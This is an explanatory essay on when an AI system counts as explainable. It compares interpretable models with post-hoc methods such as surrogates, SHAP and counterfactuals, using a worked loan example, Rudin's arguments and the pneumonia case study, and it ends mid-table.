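# When does an AI system count as explainable?

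## Two ways to make an AI system understandable

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that studies how people can understand the outputs of AI systems. It grew alongside machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many of the resulting models are too complicated for anyone to read. Developers want to understand them to find mistakes, and doctors want to understand them because they have to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing explanation methods, begins with a person whose loan application was rejected by an automated system. That person wants to know why, whether the decision was fair, and what would change it.

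There are broadly two ways to meet these demands. A developer can build a model simple enough for people to follow, or keep a complicated model and use a separate method to produce an account of what it does. A single loan application can illustrate both.

### A model that a person can follow

Suppose that a bank decides on loans with a score. It takes three facts about each applicant, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With money in thousands, the formula is:

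score = income − (2 × debt) − (5 × late payments)

The bank approves the loan if the score is 10 or more. One applicant earns 40,000 a year, owes 15,000 and has paid bills late twice. Her score is 40 − 30 − 10 = 0, so the bank refuses.

The formula is the task model, meaning the model that produces the decision, and it is also its own explanation. The applicant can redo the sum and see that her debt lowered her score by 30 points and that her postcode had no direct effect. She can also work out the result for anyone else. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls this property simulatability, meaning that a person can take the input and the model's parameters (here the three weights) and do every calculation in a reasonable time. A short decision tree, which reaches an answer through a few yes-or-no questions, has the same property. Such models are usually called interpretable.

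In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) traces scores like this one back to at least 1928, when the criminologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners points for traits such as being a "ne'er do well" to predict parole violations. Burgess chose the points by hand, but a machine learning algorithm can now choose both the inputs and the weights from data. Lenders use closely related methods. The credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and Lipton notes that the company gives interpretability as a reason.

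The form of the model does not guarantee any of this. Most readers could not follow the same kind of formula if it had 300 inputs, and Lipton argues that a very long list of rules or a very deep tree can be less transparent than a small neural network. Following a model is also not the same as understanding the world. The applicant can see from the weight of −2 on debt how the bank's formula uses debt, but not whether debt causes people to default.

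### A model that returns only the answer

Now suppose the bank replaces the score with a neural network, a model that passes the inputs through many layers of small calculations, with 50,000 weights in total. The applicant submits the same three facts and gets one word, "refuse". Even if the bank printed out every weight, neither she nor its staff could trace how her debt affected the answer.

A model can also be opaque because its owner keeps it secret. If the bank had bought the three-input score from a supplier who would not disclose the weights, the applicant would be no better off than with the neural network. Rudin counts both secret models and models too complex to understand as black boxes. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) likewise includes both proprietary software and models whose code gives no insight when inspected. Disclosure removes the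 secrecy but doesn't make a complex model easier to understand.

People usually accept complex models for their accuracy. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, although Rudin disputes that simpler models must be less accurate. A bank that keeps its neural network can still submit applications to it and record the outputs, and most methods of explaining opaque models need little more than that.

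### Explanations added afterwards

A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method, applied after training, to account for an opaque model's behaviour. There are several families of these methods, and each would give the applicant a different kind of explanation.

**Surrogate models.** The bank can run 10,000 past applications through the neural network and then train a short decision tree to predict the network's answers. The tree might refuse applicants who have debt above 12,000 and at least one late payment, and approve everyone else. Its predictions can be wrong. If the tree and the network agree on 93% of applications, the tree mispredicts the network on the other 7%. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek describe a medical example in their 2020 survey of the field, *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*. Researchers extracted a decision tree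 from a model that predicted the risk of type II diabetes, and used the tree to study how results differed between patients of different health-care providers.

**Feature attribution** methods give each input a score for its contribution to one output. Two of them, LIME and SHAP, appear throughout the literature.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the application and runs each through the opaque model. It then fits a small weighted sum to the model's outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. For example, the weight might be large for debt, smaller for late payments and almost zero for income.

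SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, divides the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output among the inputs. Each input's share is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This value is the change in the model's expected output when that input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known.

Lundberg and Lee show that, for a weighted sum with independent inputs, the SHAP value of each input is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. A reader can therefore check SHAP by hand on the bank's original score. Suppose the average applicant earns 45,000, owes 10,000 and has one late payment, which gives an average score of 20.

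| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Points in the score | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 45 | 1 | 40 | −5 |
| Debt (thousands) | 15 | 10 | −2 | −30 | −10 |
| Late payments | 2 | 1 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Total | | | | 0 | −20 |

The SHAP values add up to −20, the difference between her score and the average. They differ from the points in the score because SHAP compares her with other applicants. Her debt lowered her score by 30 points, but debt lowers the average applicant's score by 20, so its SHAP value is −10. If the average applicant also owed 15,000, debt would have a SHAP value of zero, even though the formula and her application were the same. A reader who does not know the comparison group can easily misread the SHAP values.

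The same logic applies to the neural network. If it approves 60% of applicants, the SHAP values for a refusal have to add up to −60 percentage points. The exact calculation is quick with three inputs, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional input, so software for larger models generally uses approximations.

**Similar past cases.** The bank could also show the applicant three similar applications that the network turned down, from people with debts of 14,000 to 17,000 and one or two late payments. Lipton describes how to find such cases with a neural network. A program records the values in the network's intermediate layers for the new application, then looks for past applications that produced similar values. The cases therefore resemble hers in ways the network has learned, which a loan officer may not recognise. Doctors similarly cite case studies to support a treatment.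 The applicant still has to work out what the cases have in common.

A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. This applicant might be told that they would have got the loan with 5,000 less debt. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) for people subject to automated decisions. Their example is an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have received the loan with an income of £45,000.

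Anyone can confirm the claim on the bank's original score, because a debt of 10,000 gives 40 − 20 − 10 = 10. With the neural network, someone has to search for the change by altering the application and resubmitting it until the answer flips. If it also flips at a debt of 10,000, the applicant learns how the decision depended on the facts about her, but nothing about the calculations in between. Wachter and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a layperson could hardly reason about the inside of a large model, and the model's owner does not have to give away trade secrets.

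Wachter and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual as the one that alters the input as little as possible, which requires comparing unlike changes. Either an extra 10,000 of income or a record with no late payments would also have lifted the applicant's score to 10. Whether 5,000 of debt is a smaller change than 10,000 of income depends on how one measures distance, and they report that philosophers have reached no consensus on this. They suggest that several counterfactuals will often be more informative than the single closest one. They also want the choice to reflect what a person can change. For example, the applicant can pay off debt but cannot undo a late payment.

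### One decision or the whole model

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single decision, such as this refusal, while a global one covers the model's behaviour across all applications. LIME, SHAP and the counterfactual about 5,000 of debt are local. The decision tree that imitates the network on 10,000 applications is global. The distinction hardly matters for the hand-worked score, because the same formula decides each case and describes the whole model.

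With an opaque model, a local and a global explanation can conflict without either being wrong. For example, late payments might strongly affect the network's answers for most people but make no difference for applicants without debt. A global explanation would then rank late payments near the top, while a local explanation for a debt-free applicant would give them a score of zero. Ribeiro and colleagues note more generally that features that matter globally may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa.

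A local explanation may therefore not hold for the next applicant. A weighted sum that LIME has fitted around a debt of 15,000 may be badly wrong at 40,000. Global explanations avoid this restriction, but Markus and colleagues consider them less accurate than local ones for individual predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues try to build a global view from local explanations. An algorithm picks a small set of varied, representative cases, and the user reads the explanation for each.

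### Two words with competing meanings

Researchers disagree on whether "interpretable" and "explainable" mean the same thing. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) compares the definitions in sixteen papers and finds that some authors equate the two words, but more distinguish between them. The papers are hard to classify, and the survey itself cites Lipton's article as an example of both interchangeable use and a clear distinction. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners in language technology, who also had no consensus on how to define explainability.

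Writers who distinguish interpretability from explainability define the two terms in different ways. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), defines interpretability as a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer, and explainability as an active one, which covers any procedure that aims to clarify how the model functions. By these definitions, the loan score is interpretable as it stands, and a counterfactual explanation of the neural network falls under explainability. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models whose form people can follow from the start, and uses "explainable" for adding a second model afterwards to account for a black box. In physics, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) uses interpretability for a model's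 inner workings and explainability for its scientific content.

Zhong attributes the confusion to intuitions that differ between disciplines. Lipton points to the different things people want from an interpretable model, including trust, clues about causes and a check on fairness, which do not all require the same property. As a result, a bank advertising an "explainable" loan model could mean the three-line sum or the neural network with an explanation attached.

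### The question and three answers

Markus and colleagues count an AI system as explainable if its model is interpretable, or if the model is opaque but comes with an explanation that people can understand and that is faithful, meaning it correctly describes how the model reaches its outputs. Rudin holds that high-stakes decisions call for an interpretable model, because an explanation of an opaque one cannot be completely faithful. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explainable system in terms of a target group, a context and a goal, so the same loan model could be explainable to the bank's engineers but not to the applicant.

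## The view that either route is enough

Markus and colleagues wrote their definition to guide people who build AI systems for health care. Its first route is an interpretable task model, and its second is an opaque model with a post-hoc explanation that is both interpretable and faithful. Interpretability and fidelity have two parts each:

- Interpretability requires *clarity*, meaning that the explanation gives a single, unambiguous rationale and that similar cases get similar rationales. It also requires *parsimony*, meaning that the explanation is compact and not too complex.
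- Fidelity requires *completeness*, meaning that the explanation covers the whole behaviour of the task model and so contains enough information to compute the output for a given input. It also requires *soundness*, meaning that the explanation is true of the task model.

The bank's three-input score meets all four requirements. Markus and colleagues treat fidelity as guaranteed on this route because the model itself serves as the explanation.

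The decision tree that imitates the bank's neural network does less well. It is short, and complete since it gives an answer for every applicant, but it is not fully sound because 7% of its answers differ from the network's. The counterfactual about 5,000 of debt is true of the network but far from complete, because it covers only one change to one application.

### Where the two conditions come from

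The idea of requiring both properties comes from *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), a survey of ways to explain deep neural networks. Gilpin and colleagues argue that for people to trust an opaque model, a description of it must be complete as well as understandable. By complete they mean accurate, and a description is more complete when it lets people anticipate the model's behaviour in more situations. Markus and colleagues renamed this property fidelity and used "completeness" for only one half of it.

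Gilpin and colleagues thought it was hard to make an explanation both readable and complete. They gave the example of ResNet, an image classifier with about 50 million learned parameters that performs about 10 billion operations to classify one picture. A printout of these parameters and operations would be a complete explanation, but nobody could read it, while the descriptions that people find easiest often have little predictive power. They therefore recommended judging a method by how it performs along the whole range from most readable to most complete. They did not say where on this range a system becomes explainable, but Markus and colleagues turned the range into a condition that a system either meets or fails.

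### The case for the definition

People often cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, which is a good reason to make fidelity a separate requirement. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They imagine a language model whose explanations highlight random ordinary words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, because they would trust the answers whose highlights looked sensible. Yet the highlights would show nothing about how the model reached its answers.

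The stakes are higher if a judge receives a prediction about reoffending with a convincing but false explanation of it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case, and Gilpin and colleagues call it unethical to build trust with a simplified description whose limits users cannot understand. The definition excludes such explanations, as well as true but unreadable ones like the printout of ResNet's operations.

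Another advantage is that the definition applies to the whole system, which is just the task model on the first route but also includes the post-hoc explanation on the second. Two hospitals could therefore run the same neural network, but only one would have an explainable system if only one gave its doctors an adequate explanation. A definition applied to the network alone would classify both systems the same way.

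The second route also allows accurate opaque models. If a neural network predicts deaths in intensive care better than any readable model, a hospital that insists on readability will make worse predictions. Markus and colleagues note that putting explainability ahead of accuracy can be called unethical, and they cite experiments in which people preferred accuracy in health care. For some tasks, there may be no readable alternative. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, prefers interpretable models where they are feasible, but says that many modern models have no known interpretable version and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

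Markus and colleagues prefer interpretable models to opaque models with post-hoc explanations. They advise developers to build an interpretable alternative and compare its performance before settling on an opaque model. Where an application requires both interpretability and fidelity, they recommend an interpretable model. They reserve post-hoc explanations for cases where explainability is "somewhat important" and the opaque model performs substantially better.

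### Most popular methods fail a strict reading

Markus and colleagues also assessed the main kinds of explanation against their four properties. The table below combines their ratings with the verdicts in their text. "Measurable" means they found a way to measure the property, but the method does not guarantee it.

| Kind of explanation | Clarity | Parsimony | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
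| Interpretable model | Met | Measurable | Met | Met |
| Surrogate of the whole model | Met | Measurable | Met | Measurable |
| Surrogate for one decision, such as LIME | No metric found | Measurable | Met | Measurable |
| Feature attribution for the whole model | Met | Met | Not met | Measurable |
| Feature attribution for one decision, such as SHAP | Measurable | Met | Not met | Measurable |
| Typical or influential cases for the whole model | Met | Met | Not met | Not met |
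| Cases or counterfactuals for one decision | Not met | Met | Not met | Not met |

Some of these ratings hold only under certain conditions. A set of overlapping rules may lack clarity because it gives two rationales for one case, and a list of feature scores is parsimonious only if the reader understands the features. The soundness rating for counterfactuals seems too low, since the bank can verify a counterfactual by resubmitting the altered application.

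Completeness is the definition's most problematic requirement. Markus and colleagues say that most post-hoc methods are feature attributions, which explain a model only partially and so do not satisfy completeness. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 70.6% had used feature attribution. On a strict reading of the definition, then, the most commonly used explanations do not make a system explainable.

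That leaves surrogate models, which are complete because they are models themselves and can produce an output for any input. To be fully sound, though, a surrogate would have to agree with the opaque model on every input, and surrogates that come close tend to lose parsimony. Gilpin and colleagues report that DeepRED, a method that turns neural networks into decision trees, produces trees that follow the network closely but can be quite large. Markus and colleagues themselves call post-hoc explanations approximations that are "by definition not completely faithful". If faithful means completely faithful, no post-hoc explanation qualifies, so the second route cannot make a system explainable.

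The distinction between surrogates and attributions is also less sharp than the table suggests. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and SHAP explanations have the same mathematical form, a starting value plus one term for each input that is present. Markus and colleagues classed LIME as a surrogate because it produces a small model that can make predictions, though they acknowledged that others class it as an attribution method. That model is only meant to be accurate near the case it explains, so LIME is complete in a much weaker sense than a tree that covers all applicants.

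### Equal scores from three different models

A very small example shows what an attribution can leave out. Suppose that the bank records two facts about each applicant as 1 or 0, namely whether she has high debt and whether she has paid late. The output is a number from 0 to 1, and a higher number means a stronger case for refusal. Consider three possible models:

- AND gives 1 only if the applicant has both problems.
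- OR gives 1 if she has at least one.
- The average adds the two inputs and divides by two.

This applicant has both problems, so her input is (1,1). The comparison case, or baseline, is an applicant with neither problem, (0,0). All three models output 1 for her and 0 for the baseline.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe a version of the Shapley value for this kind of comparison. Any input that the calculation has not yet added keeps its baseline value. With two inputs there are only two orders in which to add them, so if f is the model, the score for debt is

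½ × [f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + ½ × [f(1,1) − f(0,1)]

The three models give:

- AND: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5
- OR: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5
- Average: ½ × (0.5 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

The two inputs play the same role in each model, so late payments also score 0.5. Now suppose the applicant pays off her debt, so her input becomes (0,1).

| Model | Debt score | Late payment score | Output with both problems | Output after she clears the debt |
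|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Clearing the debt removes the whole case for refusal under AND and changes nothing under OR, but the applicant would see the same explanation in both cases. If c is the output when only one problem is present, each score is ½c + ½(1 − c). This equals ½ for any c, so she can't recover c, the value she needs, from the scores. Every score is sound, because 0.5 is the correct Shapley value in both cases, but the explanation is incomplete because nobody can work out from it what the model would do if she cleared the debt.

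Other researchers have published similar cases. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the function X1 + 2·X2·X3, where each input averages zero and the case being explained is (1,1,1). All three inputs get equal scores, although changing X2 or X3 would affect the output twice as much as changing X1. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) alters a function at a point that the Shapley calculation never uses. This changes which sets of inputs are sufficient to produce the output, but the scores stay the same.

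The missing information is about interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove that Shapley values can fully recover a model that has no interactions. For models with interactions, they add scores for combinations of inputs. In the bank's example, this gives each model three numbers, for debt, late payments and the two together. AND gets 0, 0 and 1, OR gets 1, 1 and −1, and the average gets 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The three models now have different explanations, and a reader can use each explanation to calculate the model's output if the applicant clears her debt.

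This makes the explanation much longer. A model with ten inputs can need 1,023 such numbers, one for every combination of inputs. Bordt and von Luxburg examined a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained to predict income, and found that it relied on interactions among many inputs. A full list of scores would be a complete explanation of this model, but not a parsimonious one.

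### Treating fidelity as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg would not be surprised that attributions fail a strict test, because they call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find. An explanation loses information by simplifying the model's reasoning, so it must be wrong about some inputs. Researchers can therefore keep finding counterexamples to every method without learning which methods are useful. Jacovi and Goldberg want a standard for when an explanation is "sufficiently faithful" in practice. They suggest grading faithfulness by model and task, or by region of the input, so that a method could count as faithful for film reviews but not for question answering.

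Several later works share this view. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) adopts the same "greyscale" but notes that complete fidelity is arguably possible for fully transparent models. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) concludes that explainability is "not a binary property" and lists twelve qualities of explanations to evaluate separately.

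Markus and colleagues found no way to measure the completeness of attributions, but at least one now exists. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test how well they can rebuild a model's predictions from its explanations. For SHAP and LIME, they collect the explanations of many cases and draw a curve for each input, showing the input's average score at each of its values. To predict the model's output for a new case, they read one number off each curve and add the numbers up. They calculate R², the share of the variation in the opaque model's outputs that these sums reproduce, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for always guessing the average.

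Across 13 real datasets and four types of opaque model, SHAP averaged 0.798 and LIME 0.540. Accumulated local effects and partial dependence, which plot the average effect of each input, scored 0.713 and 0.702. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, its score fell to −0.416, so the test responds to what the explanation contains.

These results do not match the yes-or-no ratings. SHAP, which Markus and colleagues rate as incomplete, did best, and LIME, which they rate as complete, did worst. LIME did badly partly because its scores were too small, and its result rose to 0.762 when Selbæk and Hammer rescaled the curves. They attribute the remaining gap between the explanations and the opaque models to interactions, which a sum of separate effects cannot convey. The test also uses hundreds of explanations at once, whereas a rejected applicant normally gets one, so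 the test probably overstates how much she could work out.

A graded measure makes the second route possible again, but a yes-or-no definition then needs a threshold, and Markus and colleagues do not give one. It is unclear whether an R² of 0.8 is enough, or 93% agreement between a surrogate and the network. An average can also conceal which applicants the errors affect. If the 7% of cases where the surrogate is wrong mostly involve self-employed applicants, the system might count as explainable for employees but not for the self-employed.

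The first route needs a threshold too. Markus and colleagues measure parsimony by, for example, the number of inputs or the depth of a decision tree, but set no limit for either. Jacovi and Goldberg add that claims of inherent interpretability need testing. Their example is attention, a mechanism in neural networks that gives some words more weight than others. Some researchers had considered it inherently interpretable, but later studies cast doubt on whether the weights showed how the models reached their answers.

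One way to set a threshold is to weigh costs and benefits. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) propose choosing the "right" level of explanation based on the audience, the possible harm, the law and the cost of providing it. This is a sensible way to decide what to build, but the threshold then varies by use, so a bank could no longer call its system explainable without saying for which use.

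### Asking for a complete answer to one question

Another way to defend the second route is to require completeness only for the question someone has asked. Moshkovitz and colleagues take a similar position. They consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but not sufficient, because a correct explanation can be too coarse to be useful. In their view, the other requirements, including how complete an explanation must be, depend on its use.

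In the two-input example, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 fully show how Shapley's method divides the difference between the applicant and the baseline, but not what would happen if she cleared her debt. A one-sentence counterfactual does show that, even though it fails the original completeness requirement. This approach fits how people usually ask for explanations, since few rejected applicants want to be able to predict the bank's decision on everyone else.

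However, this view makes the verdict depend on the question as well as the system. The same explanation can be complete for an applicant who asks what to change and useless to an auditor who asks whether the model treats two groups differently. Whoever chooses the question also has a lot of influence over the verdict. A bank that could choose it could easily find one that its explanation answers completely. Markus and colleagues warn that the people who supply explanations may select ones that suit their own goals, or offer empty ones to soothe users.

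Developers would therefore have to state the question in advance, but research papers rarely specify what an explanation should achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% contained a formal definition of what explainability was meant to achieve, although 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. These percentages are approximate, because the language model's answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 25.

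### Explainable to whom

Markus and colleagues say their terms depend on the user, who might be a developer, the system's owner or a clinician. Yet they define the four properties without mentioning a user. They chose properties that researchers could measure, because definitions based on what people understand had left "understandable" undefined. They acknowledge that researchers generally agree interpretability varies between users but do not measure it that way. They leave a standard for different users to future work.

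The definition can partly account for differences between users if evaluators specify the user when they judge whether a system is explainable. Parsimony is easy to adjust for the user, since a formula with 12 inputs may be compact for a statistician and too complex for a patient. Completeness is harder to adjust, because an explanation may contain enough information to compute the output while the user lacks the skill to do so. Soundness does not vary between users, because a false statement about the model is false for all of them.

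Naming a user also resolves an apparent conflict with *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), which classes a linear model as not explainable on its own, because its weights probably mean nothing to a layperson, but as explainable once a suitable method communicates the relevant weights clearly. Markus and colleagues would normally place a small linear model on the first route. But if the rejected applicant cannot read the bank's formula, the model is opaque to her. A plain account of how her income, debt and late payments produced a score of 0 can then serve as the explanation on the second route. This account can be completely faithful because the formula is simple enough to describe exactly. The bank's analyst can use the first route for the same model.

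A user's needs may also affect how much fidelity to require. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that for people without technical knowledge, an explanation's readability may matter much more than its fidelity. Markus and colleagues likewise prioritize interpretability for communicating with people and fidelity for checking the model. Their definition can allow for this by lowering the threshold for fidelity, but it still requires some. Once the user, the question and the thresholds are specified, their definition looks much more like the one from Leue and colleagues, which starts from a target group, a context and a goal.

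## The view that only an interpretable model is enough

Rudin rejects the second route for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail, medical treatment and credit. She argues that explanations of opaque models are unreliable, and that developers can usually do without such models. But in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write that interpretability is probably unnecessary for advertising, or where people can check and correct the output, as when a program outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan.

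### Why an explanation cannot replace the model

Rudin argues that "Explanations must be wrong," treating an explanation as a separate model that should reproduce most of an opaque model's behaviour. Suppose the bank had a completely faithful explanation of its neural network, one that reached every output in the same way. The bank could then discard the network and decide loans with the explanation. Since people can read the explanation, the bank would have an interpretable model. An explanation of a truly opaque model must therefore differ from that model somewhere.

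A partly faithful explanation leaves the user unsure when to believe it. Rudin's example is an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time and so is wrong 10% of the time. The bank can compare the outputs of its decision tree and the network to find applicants on whom they disagree. Applicants whom both reject for different reasons are much harder to find. Rudin concludes that if people cannot know whether an explanation is correct, they cannot know whether to trust it or the model.

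Rudin's main example of a model that matches another model's answers for different reasons involves COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of the COMPAS scores that included race. Race mattered in this model even after it took age and criminal history into account, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model of COMPAS can give weight to race because it cannot reproduce a nonlinear effect of age.

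An explanation can match most of a model's outputs while relying on information the model doesn't use. Suppose a model flags everyone with more than three previous arrests and uses no other information. It flags 80 of the 100 people in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B. The rule "flag everyone in group A" agrees with the model on 80 people in each group, or 80% overall, although the model has no data on group membership.

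This does not clear COMPAS of bias, and Rudin and colleagues write that its dependence on race is still unclear. ProPublica did not have the formula, so the case is stronger evidence against explanations by outsiders than against explanations in general. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published the formula.

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, accept that Rudin's worry about unfaithful explanations may hold for methods that only observe inputs and outputs. They argue that methods with access to a model's internals can be faithful, and that even an incomplete explanation can expose a fault. Rudin partly concedes the second point. She describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which indicated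 the type of X-ray machine. She writes that either an interpretable model or an explained one would have revealed the problem.

Some accurate explanations omit too much to be useful. Rudin shows heat maps of the parts of a dog photograph that an image classifier relied on. The map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so neither shows why the classifier chose one label over the other. Rudin also considers counterfactuals insufficient, because the bank doesn't know which change would be easiest for the applicant, and the easiest change may be different once the applicant starts trying. With the three-input formula, the applicant could work out every alternative herself.

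Opaque models also cause trouble in daily use. COMPAS scores leave out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to account for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. COMPAS can also require more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A readable formula with 130 inputs would have the same problem, though, because it comes from the number of inputs.

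### Why an accurate interpretable model may exist

These arguments would matter less if courts and hospitals had to choose between an opaque model and a much worse readable one. Rudin thinks they rarely do, and gives a theoretical reason. She defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose accuracy on a dataset is close to the best available. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give different accounts of one event, and the statistician Leo Breiman applied it to models. The argument has three steps:

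1. A finite dataset cannot single out one best model, so many different models may fit it about equally well.
2. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains functions that simpler functions can approximate closely.
3. Some of those simpler functions are then also in the set, and some of them are interpretable.

Rudin suspects that large Rashomon sets are common because very different methods, such as random forests and neural networks, often perform similarly on the same data. A large set also gives developers a choice of models. For example, if several decision trees are equally accurate, a doctor can pick the one that makes most sense. But equally accurate models can disagree about individuals, so the choice may also determine which applicants a bank refuses.

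Finding such a model is a separate problem. One approach is to search for the model that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the amount of accuracy the developer would give up to remove one rule. Suppose that a 5-rule model misclassifies 12% of cases and a 20-rule model misclassifies 10%. With λ = 0.01, their totals are 0.17 and 0.30, so the search prefers the short model. With λ = 0.001, the totals are 0.125 and 0.12, and the long one wins.

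CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, solves a version of this problem for lists of rules. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of three conditions holds:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the person has more than three prior offences.

Rudin reports that an interpretable model is as accurate as COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. She gives a similar example from lending, a 2018 FICO competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. An interpretable model performed just as well as the opaque ones and won a prize.

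Crook and colleagues raise three objections to the Rashomon argument. First, Rudin does not show that the sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models. Second, model types that are readable when small may become unreadable if they have to grow to match an opaque model. Third, a good simple model may exist but take too long to find, since even finding the best decision tree is computationally hard. CORELS partly answers the last objection, because it found the best rule list for the Florida data in under a minute. The first two can only be settled one dataset at a time. Rudin presents the argument as a reason to expect interpretable models in many domains, not as a proof that every domain has one.

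### A rule for using opaque models

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies would have to make sure that no such alternative exists before selling an opaque model, and selling an opaque model when one does exist could count as false advertising. She also offers a weaker rule, under which organisations that introduce opaque models would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Regulators and customers could then judge whether any gain in accuracy was worthwhile.

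The rule addresses what Rudin sees as a conflict of interest. A company can charge for a secret model with 130 inputs, but could hardly sell three rules that fit on a card. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that they then release to the public. She also warns that a mandate applied too broadly could discourage companies from useful work.

Under the strict rule, a hospital could still use an opaque model if no interpretable one performed as well. Rudin says she has not found a high-stakes application that needs an opaque model, but accepts that some may exist. She would permit the model in such a case but still consider it unexplained. Her weaker rule resembles the advice Markus and colleagues give developers, but they hold that a post-hoc explanation could make an opaque model explainable.

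### The pneumonia model

A medical case shows what people can gain from reading a model. In the mid-1990s, a research project in the United States tested machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

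The project nevertheless chose logistic regression, for reasons Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern did exist in the data, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to decide admissions would have sent the patients with asthma home.

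The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed this, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma input, but they abandoned them because they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant patients might also have received more aggressive care and so appeared to be at low risk.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. They also allowed terms for pairs of inputs:

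transformed risk = constant + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fᵢ is a curve showing how the risk score changes with one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for two inputs together. The bank's score is a special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The pneumonia model used 46 inputs and 10 pairs. Its data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission within 30 days, using a much larger dataset.

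| Method | AUC for pneumonia deaths | AUC for readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

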